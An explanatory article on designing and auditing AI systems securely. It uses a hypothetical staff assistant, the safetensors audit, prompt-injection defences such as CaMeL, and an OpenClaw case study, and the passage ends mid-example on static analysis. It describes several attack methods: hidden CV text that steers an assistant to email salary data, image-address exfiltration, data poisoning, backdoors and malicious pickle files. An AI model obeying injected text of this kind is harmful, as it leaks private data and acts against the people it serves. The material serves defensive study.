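# Security by Design and Source-Code Audits for AI Systems in Organisations

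## What is there to secure in an AI system?

Security by design means deciding what a system must withstand, and choosing an architecture that can withstand it, before anyone writes the code. The people who build and run the system then follow those decisions for as long as it is in use. In a source-code audit, people and software tools carry out a planned examination of source code (the text that programmers write and computers execute). The audit ends with a report of vulnerabilities and a check of the fixes.

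Engineers developed security by design and source-code audits for ordinary software, and organisations now apply them to AI systems. An AI system consists of a trained model and the software around it. Much of that software is ordinary, so both practices apply to it with little change. They fit the model less well, because it is produced by training rather than written by a programmer.

### A company assistant and its parts

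A company might give its staff an AI assistant. An employee could ask how many days of leave she may carry into next year, and the assistant would answer from the company's internal documents. It could also send email on her behalf.

The core of the assistant is a language model, which has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The company downloaded a model that another organisation had trained and published. Its engineers then used a few hundred lines of code to fine-tune the model, training it further, for a shorter time, on several thousand past questions and good answers from the help desk. The result is a file containing billions of numbers, called model weights, which determine how the model behaves.

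The company uses the file by running an inference server, a program that loads a model and answers requests with it. Outside developers wrote this server and published its source code. The company's own developers wrote the application code, which sits between the employee and the inference server. When a question arrives, the application searches the internal documents for relevant passages and assembles a prompt, the full text that goes into the model. The prompt contains standing instructions (the system prompt), the passages, and the question. The inference server sends back the model's continuation of the prompt. If that text is an answer, the application displays it. If it is a request in an agreed format to use a tool, the application runs the tool, in this case a short program that logs in to the company's mail system and sends a message.

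So the model only produces text and never sends an email itself. The application code and the mail account's permissions determine what effects that text can have.

### Three things called "the algorithm"

A manager who asks for an audit of "the AI algorithm" could mean the source code, the learned weights or the whole system, and an auditor would have to do different work for each.

"Algorithm" has a narrower technical meaning than most people expect. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, uses "machine learning algorithm" only for the procedure that determines a model's parameters from data. The model is the mathematical construct that then turns inputs into predictions. In this sense, the algorithm has finished running before the assistant answers its first question. A programmer can read the algorithm in the training and fine-tuning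 code, but would learn almost nothing from it about what the assistant will reply.

An AI system's replies depend heavily on its model's weights. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes these weights from the source code that defines the model's architecture. Engineers can keep versions of that code, trace its origin and reproduce it, as with any other code. The final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to track everything that went into them. The guidance advises organisations to record which parts their secure development practices do not cover.

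A source-code audit reads code. For the assistant, that works out as follows.

| Part | What it consists of | Where it came from | Does a code audit read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Text | The model's producer; the help desk | No, only the code that collects and filters it |
| Fine-tuning code | Source code | The company | Yes |
| Model file | Weights, in some formats with program code packed in | Training | Not the weights; yes for the code that loads the file |
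| Inference server | Source code | Outside developers | Yes, if the company includes it in the scope |
| Application code | Source code and the system prompt | The company | Yes |
| Internal documents | Text | Staff, and outsiders whose letters and CVs the company files | No |
| Email tool | Source code and a mail account | The company | Yes, ideally with the account's permissions |

Booth and colleagues do not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code, because they assume that all of it should be checked for vulnerabilities before use.

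An attacker faces the whole system, which can be insecure even when each part looks sound. An email tool and a document search may each do exactly what their developers intended. But if the company connects them through a model that anyone's text can steer, an attacker could use the model to find company documents and email them out.

### What can go wrong, and the words for it

Most of what the company has to fear falls under three kinds of violation that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. For the assistant, release could be a leaked salary review, modification could be a doctored travel policy or a swapped model file, and denial of use could be a flood of requests that stops the inference server. Saltzer and Schroeder added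 that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which here would include an employee who asks the assistant about a colleague's disciplinary record.

A *vulnerability* is a fault in design, code or configuration that an attacker can use to break a security requirement. For example, if the application searches the documents with an administrator's rights regardless of who is asking, any employee can read the salary review by requesting it, even though no single line of code is wrong.

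A *CVE* is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, with a number such as CVE-2024-50050. A flaw in the widely used inference server would normally get an entry, but one in the company's private application code normally would not, since nobody else runs that code. The catalogue is growing fast, partly because of AI. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the catalogue, counted more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September. One specialist told Starks that a large and growing share of new entries lack a machine-readable name for the affected software, which makes it harder for the company to check automatically each morning whether its inference server is on the list.

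*Severity* is a rating of how much damage a vulnerability allows and how easily an attacker can use it. The most common scale runs from 0 to 10. A fault that lets a stranger on the internet run commands on the inference server would score near the top, while one that shows a logged-in employee the titles of documents she cannot open would score much lower.

A *threat model* is a written account of what is protected, from whom, and how it could be attacked. The assistant's threat model would list the documents, the mail account and the weights, and name both outsiders and curious staff as possible attackers. It would also mark each *trust boundary*, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The assistant has one where a stranger's CV enters the prompt, and another where the model's output reaches the email tool.

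Several kinds of test can reveal vulnerabilities. *Static analysis* checks source code automatically, without running it, and could flag a line in the application that pastes the employee's question straight into a database command. *Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail, such as millions of malformed requests to the inference server. In a *penetration test*, people with the company's permission try to break into the running assistant and the machines it depends on. *Red teaming* is authorised adversarial testing of an AI system that also covers how its model behaves. For example, testers might try to persuade the assistant to send them the board minutes.

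AI systems face some attacks that ordinary software does not face in this form. Booth and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to a blurred boundary between code and data, combined with the use of plain human language to operate the system. In *prompt injection*, a language model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. For example, a job applicant could add a line in white type at the foot of a CV, asking an AI assistant to send the latest salary review to an outside address. When a recruiter has the assistant summarise the CV, the model receives that line in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions.

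*Data poisoning* means planting harmful examples in training data to change what the model learns. An insider might add fifty invented answers to the help-desk records, all giving a fraudster's account number for repaying travel advances. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input. For example, an assistant might work normally until a question contains one odd phrase, then attach a confidential file. Poisoned data can put a backdoor into the model's weights. A dishonest programmer can also write one into the application's code, where an auditor has a better chance of finding it.

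### Audits that ask something else

Companies also commission audits of AI systems for bias, accuracy and legal compliance, and passing a security audit does not show that a system would pass these. The assistant might resist every attack and still tell staff the wrong leave entitlement, write warmer references for men than for women, or keep personal data for longer than the law permits. Booth and colleagues limit their guidance to cybersecurity and name privacy, intellectual property and bias as risks that organisations must also manage.

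Security overlaps with other subjects. A leaked salary review, for example, is a security failure and very probably a breach of data-protection law as well. But a security auditor asks what an adversary could make the system do, while someone checking accuracy asks how often it is wrong in ordinary use. The two tasks therefore require different methods and people with different qualifications.

### Where security by design came from

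The idea is about as old as shared computers. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer described five design principles he saw in Multics, an early multi-user system, in a 1974 article. The next year he and Michael Schroeder expanded the article and lengthened the list to eight.

Two of the eight principles tie design directly to auditing. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that a mistake that opens an unwanted path goes unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Somebody therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which works only if the design is small and simple. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that someone must audit when a question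 of misuse comes up. An email tool that can send only to company addresses applies this principle.

The other six apply to the assistant without much strain:

- Fail-safe defaults: access requires explicit permission, so a document that nobody has classified stays closed.
- Complete mediation: the application checks the employee's rights at every retrieval.
- Open design: protection must not depend on attackers' ignorance, so a secret system prompt is no safeguard.
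- Separation of privilege: two keys are better than one, for instance a person's confirmation before any message goes outside.
- Least common mechanism: users share as little machinery as possible, since a shared store of recent answers could carry one employee's data to another.
- Psychological acceptability: the controls are easy enough that people use them correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered these as warnings, not absolute rules. They wrote that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and that success is hard to demonstrate because the goal is to prevent all unauthorised use. Proving that a system achieves this would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat.

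Microsoft turned such principles into a company procedure. By its own account, it launched its Trustworthy Computing initiative in January 2002, when malicious software was spreading among newly connected home computers. Product teams first held "security pushes", concentrated periods of threat modelling, code review and testing, on products such as Windows Server 2003. The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which spreads the same activities throughout development, followed in July 2004, according to its architect, Steve Lipner, in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

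*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Software is secure by design if its makers architect, design and implement it to protect itself and its information and to resist attack. It is secure by default if its makers assume that flaws remain and so ship it with few features switched on and few privileges. Microsoft was making the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) mandatory for software that handles personal data, serves an organisation or connects to a network, and the staff assistant would have met all three criteria. A team independent of the developers carried out a final review before release. Lipner and Howard reported that Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling as the most valuable element of the SDL. They regarded penetration testing as a check on readiness, not a way to achieve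 security, and believed that if it found many faults, the earlier phases had failed.

The SDL applied to only one company. In April 2023, CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries issued guidance for all technology manufacturers. CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023) criticised manufacturers for relying on fixing vulnerabilities after delivery and leaving customers to apply the patches at their own expense. The agencies asked manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about faults, and put senior executives in charge of the change. They acknowledged that products built this way would still have vulnerabilities, and warned against judging a manufacturer harshly for a high number of CVEs, since this can be a sign of healthy testing.

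The October 2023 edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* explicitly extended the principles to makers of AI systems and models. In November, CISA (2023) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for developing all types of AI systems.

The campaign worked by persuasion. Its leaders, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, helped win pledges from hundreds of companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*. Both have since left CISA, and in November 2026 they founded a nonprofit to continue the work. Zabierek and Lord (2026), in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, argue that most of the many defects AI tools now find have been in shipped code for years and belong to classes that were already notorious two decades ago.

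Making the maker responsible for security is harder with an AI system because it has several makers. One organisation trained the assistant's model, outside developers maintain the inference server, and the company wrote the application. The company is therefore a maker to its staff but a customer of the model's producer. Booth and colleagues expect such parties to share responsibility, and suggest an agreement that assigns each security task to one of them and states how that party will attest to having done it. A company that has downloaded a free model and a free inference server may have nobody to sign such an agreement with, and would then be responsible for the tasks itself.

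## How is security designed into an AI system before the code is written?

Secure design of the staff assistant starts with its threat model. The developers, whoever runs the mail system, and someone from human resources who knows what the documents contain can write a first version. They list what is worth protecting, draw how data moves, and identify the attackers. From this they derive threats, turn the threats into requirements, and choose an architecture that can meet those requirements. Official guidelines also place this work at the design stage, when changing a decision means redrawing a diagram rather than rewriting a program.

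### From a list of assets to a testable requirement

The group first lists the assets and notes whether the harm to each would come from disclosure, modification or loss of use. The downloaded model's weights, for example, are already public, so nobody gains by stealing them, but an attacker who replaced the file could change every answer. The fine-tuned weights need more care, because a model can memorise parts of its training text, and here that text includes help-desk records with personal details. The mail account's password is also an asset, though people who think mainly of documents may forget it.

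Next, the group draws the data flows, with one arrow for each transfer. It marks a trust boundary wherever the author of the data has fewer rights than the program that receives it, which gives the assistant at least five trust boundaries.

| Crossing | Who may have written the data | What the data could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Question enters the application | Any employee | The search and the prompt |
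| Passage from a document enters the prompt | Staff, applicants, suppliers | Everything the model then produces |
| Model output reaches the email tool | In effect, anyone whose text was in the prompt | Messages sent in the employee's name |
| Model file reaches the inference server | The model's producer, or whoever replaced the file | The server and every answer |
| Help-desk records enter fine-tuning | Help-desk staff and the people who wrote to them | The fine-tuned weights |

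A stranger's sentence in the prompt can determine what the model sends to the email tool. Developers can easily misjudge this risk because they chose the model and wrote the application around it, so its output looks like internal data. It is safest to trust the output no more than the least trustworthy text in the model's input.

The group then lists possible attackers and what each can already do. A job applicant has no account but controls every word of their CV. A curious employee has an account and can ask as many questions as she likes. A stranger on the internet can publish a model file under a name that resembles the real producer's. If the company decides not to defend against its own system administrators, it records that decision so that nobody later assumes the system is protected against them.

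The group finds threats by asking what each attacker could do at each crossing. STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft, covers six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. At the email tool, spoofing would be a message in the employee's name that she never asked for, and repudiation would be a dispute over whether she or the assistant sent it. Some threats appear only when the group follows one attacker across several crossings. For example, the applicant's white text enters the document store with the CV, the search brings it into a prompt, the model turns it into a tool request, and the email tool sends out the salary review.

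The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published a threat model of this kind for OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on its user's computer. Each entry pairs a threat with a mitigation. In one entry, the threat is that the agent kept login tokens in unencrypted files, so anyone who could read the disk could take over the connected accounts. The mitigation is to store the tokens in the operating system's key store.

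A threat helps developers and testers only when it is restated as a requirement that a system can pass or fail. A requirement works better if it names an event that must not happen, whatever text the model produces, and includes a test. "The assistant must resist prompt injection" is too broad to pass, because no finite number of failed attacks would prove that it does. Three testable requirements for the assistant could read as follows.

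1. For every search, the application passes the signed-in employee's identity to the document store, and the store returns only passages that she could open herself. *Test:* an account without personnel rights asks 200 questions whose answers stand only in personnel files. The log of prompts contains no passage from those files.
2. The email tool sends a message outside the company only after the employee has confirmed the recipients, text and attachments on a screen that the application generates without the model. *Test:* the tester replaces the model with a stub, a dummy program that requests an outside message every time. No message leaves without a confirmation.
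3. The inference server loads a model file only if the file is in the safetensors format and its cryptographic fingerprint is on a list that two named people have approved. *Test:* the tester offers a file in another format, a file with one changed byte and an unlisted file. The server refuses all three and logs each refusal.

The stub in the second test represents a model that does whatever an attacker wants. If the stub cannot send a message without confirmation, then injected text cannot make a real model send one without confirmation, however it is worded. The test would not detect an employee who confirms messages without reading them.

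The requirements then narrow the choice of architecture. The email tool could run inside the application and share its memory, including the mail password, but then a flaw in the code that reads CVs might expose the password. A separate service could hold the password and accept only structured requests. A third option is for the assistant to save a draft in the employee's mailbox for her to send. The application then needs no permission to send mail, and she would have confirmed the message anyway, but no message can go out while she is unavailable.

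An auditor can also use the finished threat model to decide where to start reading the code. For *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023), the security firm Trail of Bits first modelled the threats to YOLOv7, a program that recognises objects in images. It then reviewed the components that mattered most in the threat scenarios and found twelve security issues, five of them high severity.

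### Old principles for a program that reads strangers' text

Saltzer and Schroeder's principles assume that a program does what its programmer wrote. This assumption is weaker for a language model with access to tools, because its behaviour depends partly on the input it has just processed. The principles still apply, but the designer has to apply them to the code around the model.

Least privilege normally means giving each program a fixed set of rights, but a fixed set is too coarse for the assistant. It needs the mail tool when an employee dictates a note to her team, but not when summarising a CV. The application can therefore issue each request a token that expires in minutes, opens only that employee's documents, and excludes the mail tool whenever the prompt contains text from outside. The tools hold the credentials, and passwords should not appear in the prompt, because an attacker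 who can steer the model can get it to repeat anything the prompt contains.

Safe defaults matter most when something is new or broken. A new tool stays off until somebody switches it on for a stated purpose. If the service that looks up employees' access rights stops responding, the search returns nothing. Developers under pressure to keep a product running are tempted to let it return everything instead.

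Complete mediation requires the check on each access to apply to the action that will actually take place. Suppose an application allows mail only to company addresses, but the mail system forwards "recruiting-partners", an address in the company's domain, to three outside agencies. The application would have to check the final recipients to stop the message, because the address itself would pass. Checks also have to reflect current permissions. If an employee loses access to a folder while an assistant is partway through an hour-long task for them, the assistant should lose access at the same moment.

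Separation of duties builds on the two-keys principle that whoever proposes a sensitive action cannot also approve it. Some designers have a second language model, instead of a person or a fixed rule, approve what the first one proposes. That adds some protection, but if both models read the same CV, white text in it can influence both. The principle also applies to staff, so the developer who writes a new tool should not also grant it rights in the mail system.

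### A file format with no place for code

A good design choice can remove a whole class of vulnerability, so developers don't have to avoid it each time they write code. The choice of model file format is a clear example in AI software.

For years, programmers commonly saved models with pickle, Python's built-in way of writing objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program executes them in order. One instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. A legitimate file uses these instructions to call functions such as the one that reassembles a table of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands. These commands run with all the rights of the inference server while the file is loading, before anyone queries the model, and the model may still work perfectly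 afterwards.

Filtering gives only partial protection. A scanner can look for the names of dangerous functions, but Python has many functions, and an attacker needs only one that the scanner's makers overlooked. PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, added a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions, and made it the default in 2025. The release that made it the default also fixed CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability that let a crafted file run code despite the restriction.

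The safetensors format, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without executable instructions. The file starts with the length of the header, followed by the header itself, which lists each tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) with its name, number type, dimensions, and start and end positions. The rest of the file contains the numbers. The loader reads the header, checks the positions and copies the numbers. It has no operation for calling a function named in the file, so an attacker cannot insert a function call for it to run.

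Hugging Face and the research groups EleutherAI and Stability AI wanted an outside opinion on the safetensors format before making it their default. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reports that two consultants from Trail of Bits spent a week in March 2023 on the library's code. They ran static analysis, read the code by hand, and generated random inputs to check that saved data came back unchanged. They reported ten findings, none rated high severity: three medium, three low, three informational and one whose severity they could not determine.

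Dahlgren and colleagues found that the loader did not check whether the file ended where the header implied. An attacker could append a second file in another format, and two programs could then load different models from the same file. They demonstrated this with their own report, a PDF that also opens as a ZIP archive containing four examples. They also found that Hugging Face's loader rejected files whose headers listed the same name twice, but some other programs kept the first entry and some the last, so a company could inspect one set of weights and run another.

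The finding of undetermined severity concerned a script that came with the library and converted old PyTorch files to safetensors. The script opened the old files with the unrestricted pickle loader, so a malicious file could run its code during the conversion meant to make it safe. The auditors left the severity open because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its public servers.

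A month later, the auditors checked the fixes and judged nine of the ten findings resolved. The fix for the conversion script was a warning and a confirmation prompt, so anyone who clicks through is still at risk. Hugging Face reversed its fix for the tenth finding, which concerned empty tensors, because PyTorch produces files that contain them. In EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the three organisations gave the result as a reason to make the format standard.

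A company that accepts only safetensors files no longer has to check whether a model file contains commands, which is the kind of attack the format was built to exclude. It still has to consider where files are converted to safetensors, preferably on an isolated machine with no credentials. The weights may also contain a backdoor, which the format would preserve.

Even a safer format needs a program to parse it. ExecuTorch, a PyTorch project for running models on phones and other small devices, has its own model format and a runtime written in C++, which leaves memory safety largely to the programmer. The open-source audit organisation OSTIF reports that Trail of Bits examined ExecuTorch's file parsing, model loading and runtime in early 2026 and found 42 issues with security impact, eight of them with high impact. That audit covered more code than the safetensors audit, so the totals are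 not comparable. But the safetensors library is written in Rust, which rules out most memory errors, and Dahlgren and colleagues gave it their top rating for memory safety.

### Limiting prompt injection by structure

Prompt injection has no fix as simple as a file format, because a prompt has no header that separates instructions from data. Many products therefore scan incoming text for suspicious wording or train the model to ignore commands in documents. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using attackers who adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had usually reported rates near zero. Such defences may still deter casual attempts, but they are too weak to rely on when one successful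 attack can expose the personnel files.

The alternative is to assume that injected text will sometimes steer the model, and to design the system so that this does little harm. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison offered a rule of thumb: avoid the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can leak data on a stranger's instruction, and removing any one of them prevents this. For the staff assistant, it is usually easiest to remove outside communication while a CV is in the prompt. But the designer has to account for every channel. If the application displays images from the web, an attacker can have the model write an image address that contains a salary figure, and the employee's browser will send the figure to the attacker when it fetches the image.

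*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) generalises the idea into the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that achieve this to different degrees.

- In the *action-selector* pattern, the model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees what comes back.
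- With *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. A CV can still affect the wording of a message, but cannot add a second one.
- *Map-reduce* gives each document to a separate run of the model, which may return only something narrow, such as yes or no to "five years' experience?". One applicant's hidden text then cannot affect the verdict on another.
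- The *dual-model* pattern uses one model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and another that reads the text but has no tools.
- In *code-then-execute*, the model writes a complete program for the task, and ordinary software runs it.
- *Context minimisation* deletes text from the prompt once it has served its purpose, so that an employee's own hostile wording cannot influence the final answer.

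Each pattern gives up some flexibility. An action selector does little more than match requests to a fixed list of actions, and map-reduce cannot answer a question that requires reading two documents together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this tradeoff. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific jobs with the most restrictive pattern each job allows.

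*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that combines several of these ideas and also records where data came from. Suppose a recruiter types, "Summarise the CV from Ms Okafor and send it to the hiring manager." A privileged model receives only that sentence and writes a short program that finds the CV, has it summarised, looks up the manager's address and sends the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it reaches the summary step, it passes the CV to a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return text.

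The interpreter also labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A summary of the CV inherits the CV's labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy written in code, such as a rule that a message may go only to people entitled to read everything in it. White text in the CV can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program or change the recipient. If the recruiter had asked for a reply to the address given in the CV, the address would carry an "untrusted" label, and the policy could require her to confirm it.

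Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. The agent completed 77 percent of the tasks with CaMeL's security guarantee in force, against 84 percent for the same kind of agent with no defence. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. A loss of seven points is modest for a security guarantee, but it is uneven across tasks. CaMeL does badly when the plan depends on the untrusted text, as in "do whatever the to-do list in this email says", and people would like to give an assistant this sort of task.

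The guarantee also has limits. Somebody has to write the policies, and a loose policy permits a leak. If the policies require confirmation too often, employees will stop reading the requests. CaMeL also does not protect the content of a text. An applicant can still manipulate the summary to describe him as an exceptional candidate, and no rule about data flow would stop this attack from misleading a recruiter.

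Architectural defences against prompt injection also do not fix the ordinary security weaknesses of agents, which still need standard security methods. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, argue that many vulnerabilities in agents belong to classes already familiar from earlier computing systems. Li, Li and Li (2026) add that the two kinds of problem make each other worse, and that hidden instructions do more damage when permissions are broad, isolation is weak and nobody vets the extensions.

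### OpenClaw, where the design came afterwards

OpenClaw is an example of a system whose environment changed faster than its threat model. It is an open-source agent that reads files, runs commands and takes orders through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. By the project's own account, it began as an experiment on its founder's Mac in Vienna. *OpenClaw Security Report*, by the security firm CertiK, says that the agent's security model originally assumed a trusted local environment, and that the project had more than 300,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026.

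The assumption was in the gateway, the program that receives every request to the agent. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* explains that the gateway accepted any connection from the same machine without a login. This is defensible on a laptop, but many people put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives internet traffic and passes it on. When this setup was configured carelessly, every outside request appeared to come from the machine itself, and the gateway gave strangers full control. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly obtained access keys and months of chat histories this way, and could run commands as administrator.

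The number of installations open to this is uncertain. According to SecurityWeek, the scanning company Censys found 21,639 instances on the public internet on 31 January 2026. CertiK reports more than 135,000 in 82 countries, using data up to mid-March. Growth and differences in method may each explain part of the gap, and neither figure measures how many instances would have let an attacker in.

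The identity checks on chat services were weak too. Entries in GitLab's advisory database describe a list of approved Telegram users that could match on usernames, which people can change and others can take over, although a permanent numeric identifier was available. With one Slack setting, anyone who could send the agent a direct message could run privileged commands. CertiK counted more than 60 ways to bypass such lists. It also found a recurring gap between what OpenClaw checked and what it then did. For example, one rule blocked the full spelling of an option but allowed its abbreviation, and restrictions on one session did not carry over to the sessions it started. Several modules had their own code for checking file paths, each with different errors. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, these are failures of complete mediation.

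Counts of vulnerabilities should be treated as cautiously as counts of installations. In February, the security company AISLE counted 73 disclosed vulnerabilities, 15 of which its own AI system had found. By mid-March, CertiK had counted more than 280 advisories. *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* gives the fullest first-hand figures. The OpenClaw project received 1,309 reports from 10 January to 30 April, published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical.

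Those rejections depend on the project's own threat model, which assumes one trusted person per agent. Under that model, "the agent runs commands" describes intended behaviour. The maintainers apply the same reasoning to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. They object that the researchers had switched off the guardrails and the sandbox (the isolated area that limits what a program can touch), and they tell companies to run separate agents with separate credentials for each group of people who trust one another. The objection is fair but incomplete, because even an agent with a single owner reads web pages and messages by other people. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* identifies the central flaw as the lack of an enforceable boundary between such content and the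 agent's most powerful tools.

The repairs amount to a threat model in reverse, in which known failures show where the boundaries should have been. The project wrote down its trust assumptions, at first mainly so that maintainers could sort real reports from false ones. It moved functions out of the core into plugins. In *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, the OpenClaw project describes further changes and is candid about their limits:

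- A shared library confines file operations to a given folder. It does not restrain a plugin that may run arbitrary commands.
- Outgoing traffic passes through a proxy. The earlier method checked a web address and then fetched it, but an attacker could change where the address pointed between the two steps. Some kinds of connection still bypass the proxy.
- The approval step now looks for commands nested inside other commands. The project found that users who saw too many requests switched approvals off altogether, so it is also trying to ask less often.
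- A set of 148 static-analysis rules, each drawn from a past report or review, checks new code for the return of old mistakes.

The maintainers say that some of the work took features away from ordinary users, mostly to counter threats that arise when several people share an agent.

Version 2.0 followed in August 2026 and moved user session records into a database (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). The project had planned this so that the agent would touch fewer loose files. The release also introduced cloud sessions that several people can share, which weakens the assumption of one trusted user. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register, a new sandbox for untrusted code was off by default, and passwords and keys were stored unencrypted.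 The principle of safe defaults would have required the sandbox to be on by default.

In September the OpenClaw project announced that Trail of Bits had completed a broad audit, which OpenAI sponsored through its Patch the Planet initiative. The available figures come from another AI-written summary, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), which lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, with two rated high, sixteen medium, six low and none critical. The project has fixed all those it could act on. Several of the recurring faults resemble those CertiK described in March. Permissions did not always follow a request through all its steps, and OpenClaw sometimes checked one object and then used another. Long-running tasks could keep access after the owner had withdrawn it.

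## How is a source-code audit of AI software carried out?

A source-code audit begins with an agreement about what to examine and ends when somebody has checked the repairs. In between, auditors read the code, run tools on it and try to prove that the faults they find matter. These steps overlap, and auditors often write a new search rule for their tools based on a fault they noticed while reading.

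| Step | Who does it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and access | Client and auditors | A fixed version of the code, a time budget, questions to answer |
| Threat model | Auditors, with the developers' help | Attackers and what each might try |
| Map of entry points | Auditors | The places where outside data enters the code |
| Manual reading | Auditors | Faults that depend on what the code is meant to do |
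| Static analysis | Auditors, with tools | Suspicious lines to check |
| Fuzzing | Auditors, with tools | Inputs that make the program fail |
| Proof | Auditors | A working attack, or one suspicion fewer |
| Severity rating | Auditors | An order for the repairs |
| Report | Auditors | A description of each fault and a suggested fix |
| Fix | Developers | Changed code |
| Re-check | Auditors | A status for each finding |

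Three published audits by Trail of Bits illustrate these steps. They cover ExecuTorch, YOLOv7 (an image-recognition program) and Gradio (a tool for building web interfaces to models).

### Scope, access and entry points

The client and the auditors first agree on which code to examine and how long to spend on it. They pick one exact version, because developers keep changing the code during the audit. In *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren (2026) report that they worked from 12 January to 11 February 2026, with nine engineer-weeks (an engineer-week is one person's work for a week) and full access to the source code and documentation.

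They also wrote down the questions they wanted to answer, including whether a malformed model file could corrupt the program's memory and whether the Python tools for developers could be made to run an attacker's code. Such questions help auditors divide a limited budget and let the client see later which ones were answered.

For the staff assistant, the company would hand over its application code, the fine-tuning code, the email tool and the mail account's permissions. It would also set up a test copy with invented documents, and decide whether the auditors should read the inference server's code or only its configuration.

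Auditors use a threat model to decide where to look in the code. If the company already has one, they can start from that. Otherwise they make one. *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit by Trail of Bits in which two consultants spent two engineer-weeks on the threat model, and two others then spent two engineer-weeks on the code. The threat model covered six kinds of actor, from a user who submits an image to a contributor who slips malicious code into the project. Trail of Bits grouped its twelve scenarios under compromise of the training data, of the host machine, and of the YOLO program itself. In one scenario, a web domain that supplies training images expires, and an attacker takes it over and serves altered pictures.

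The auditors then locate each entry point in the code. YOLOv7 accepts configuration files, model weights, ZIP archives, images, videos and live streams. For each of these, the auditors note which function handles the data first and what that function can do. Configuration files should be included even though they look harmless. YOLOv7 passed text from its configuration file to Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, so anyone who could get a user to load a doctored file could run commands on that user's machine.

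### Reading the code by hand

Auditors follow the data inward from each entry point and identify the assumptions about it that are built into the code. Crighton and colleagues found that YOLOv7 checked whether a link led to YouTube by searching for "youtube.com/" anywhere in the address. An attacker could pass this check by adding those characters to the end of a link to another site. The code runs as written, so an auditor must know what the check is for to see the fault.

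ExecuTorch had a similar fault in code that copies tensors to and from a graphics processor. One function calculated the size of each element correctly but did not use the result, and instead reserved four bytes per element. A tensor of eight-byte integers therefore needed twice the memory reserved.

Reading source code is slow, and few clients can pay to have every line read. Cygan and colleagues decided that ExecuTorch was too large to read in full, so they looked for error patterns that recurred across the code.

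### How static analysis follows data to a dangerous call

Several YOLOv7 functions ran the version-control program git by building a command as text. In simplified form, one of them did this:

```python
command = f"git -C {path} describe --tags"
subprocess.check_output(command, shell=True)
```

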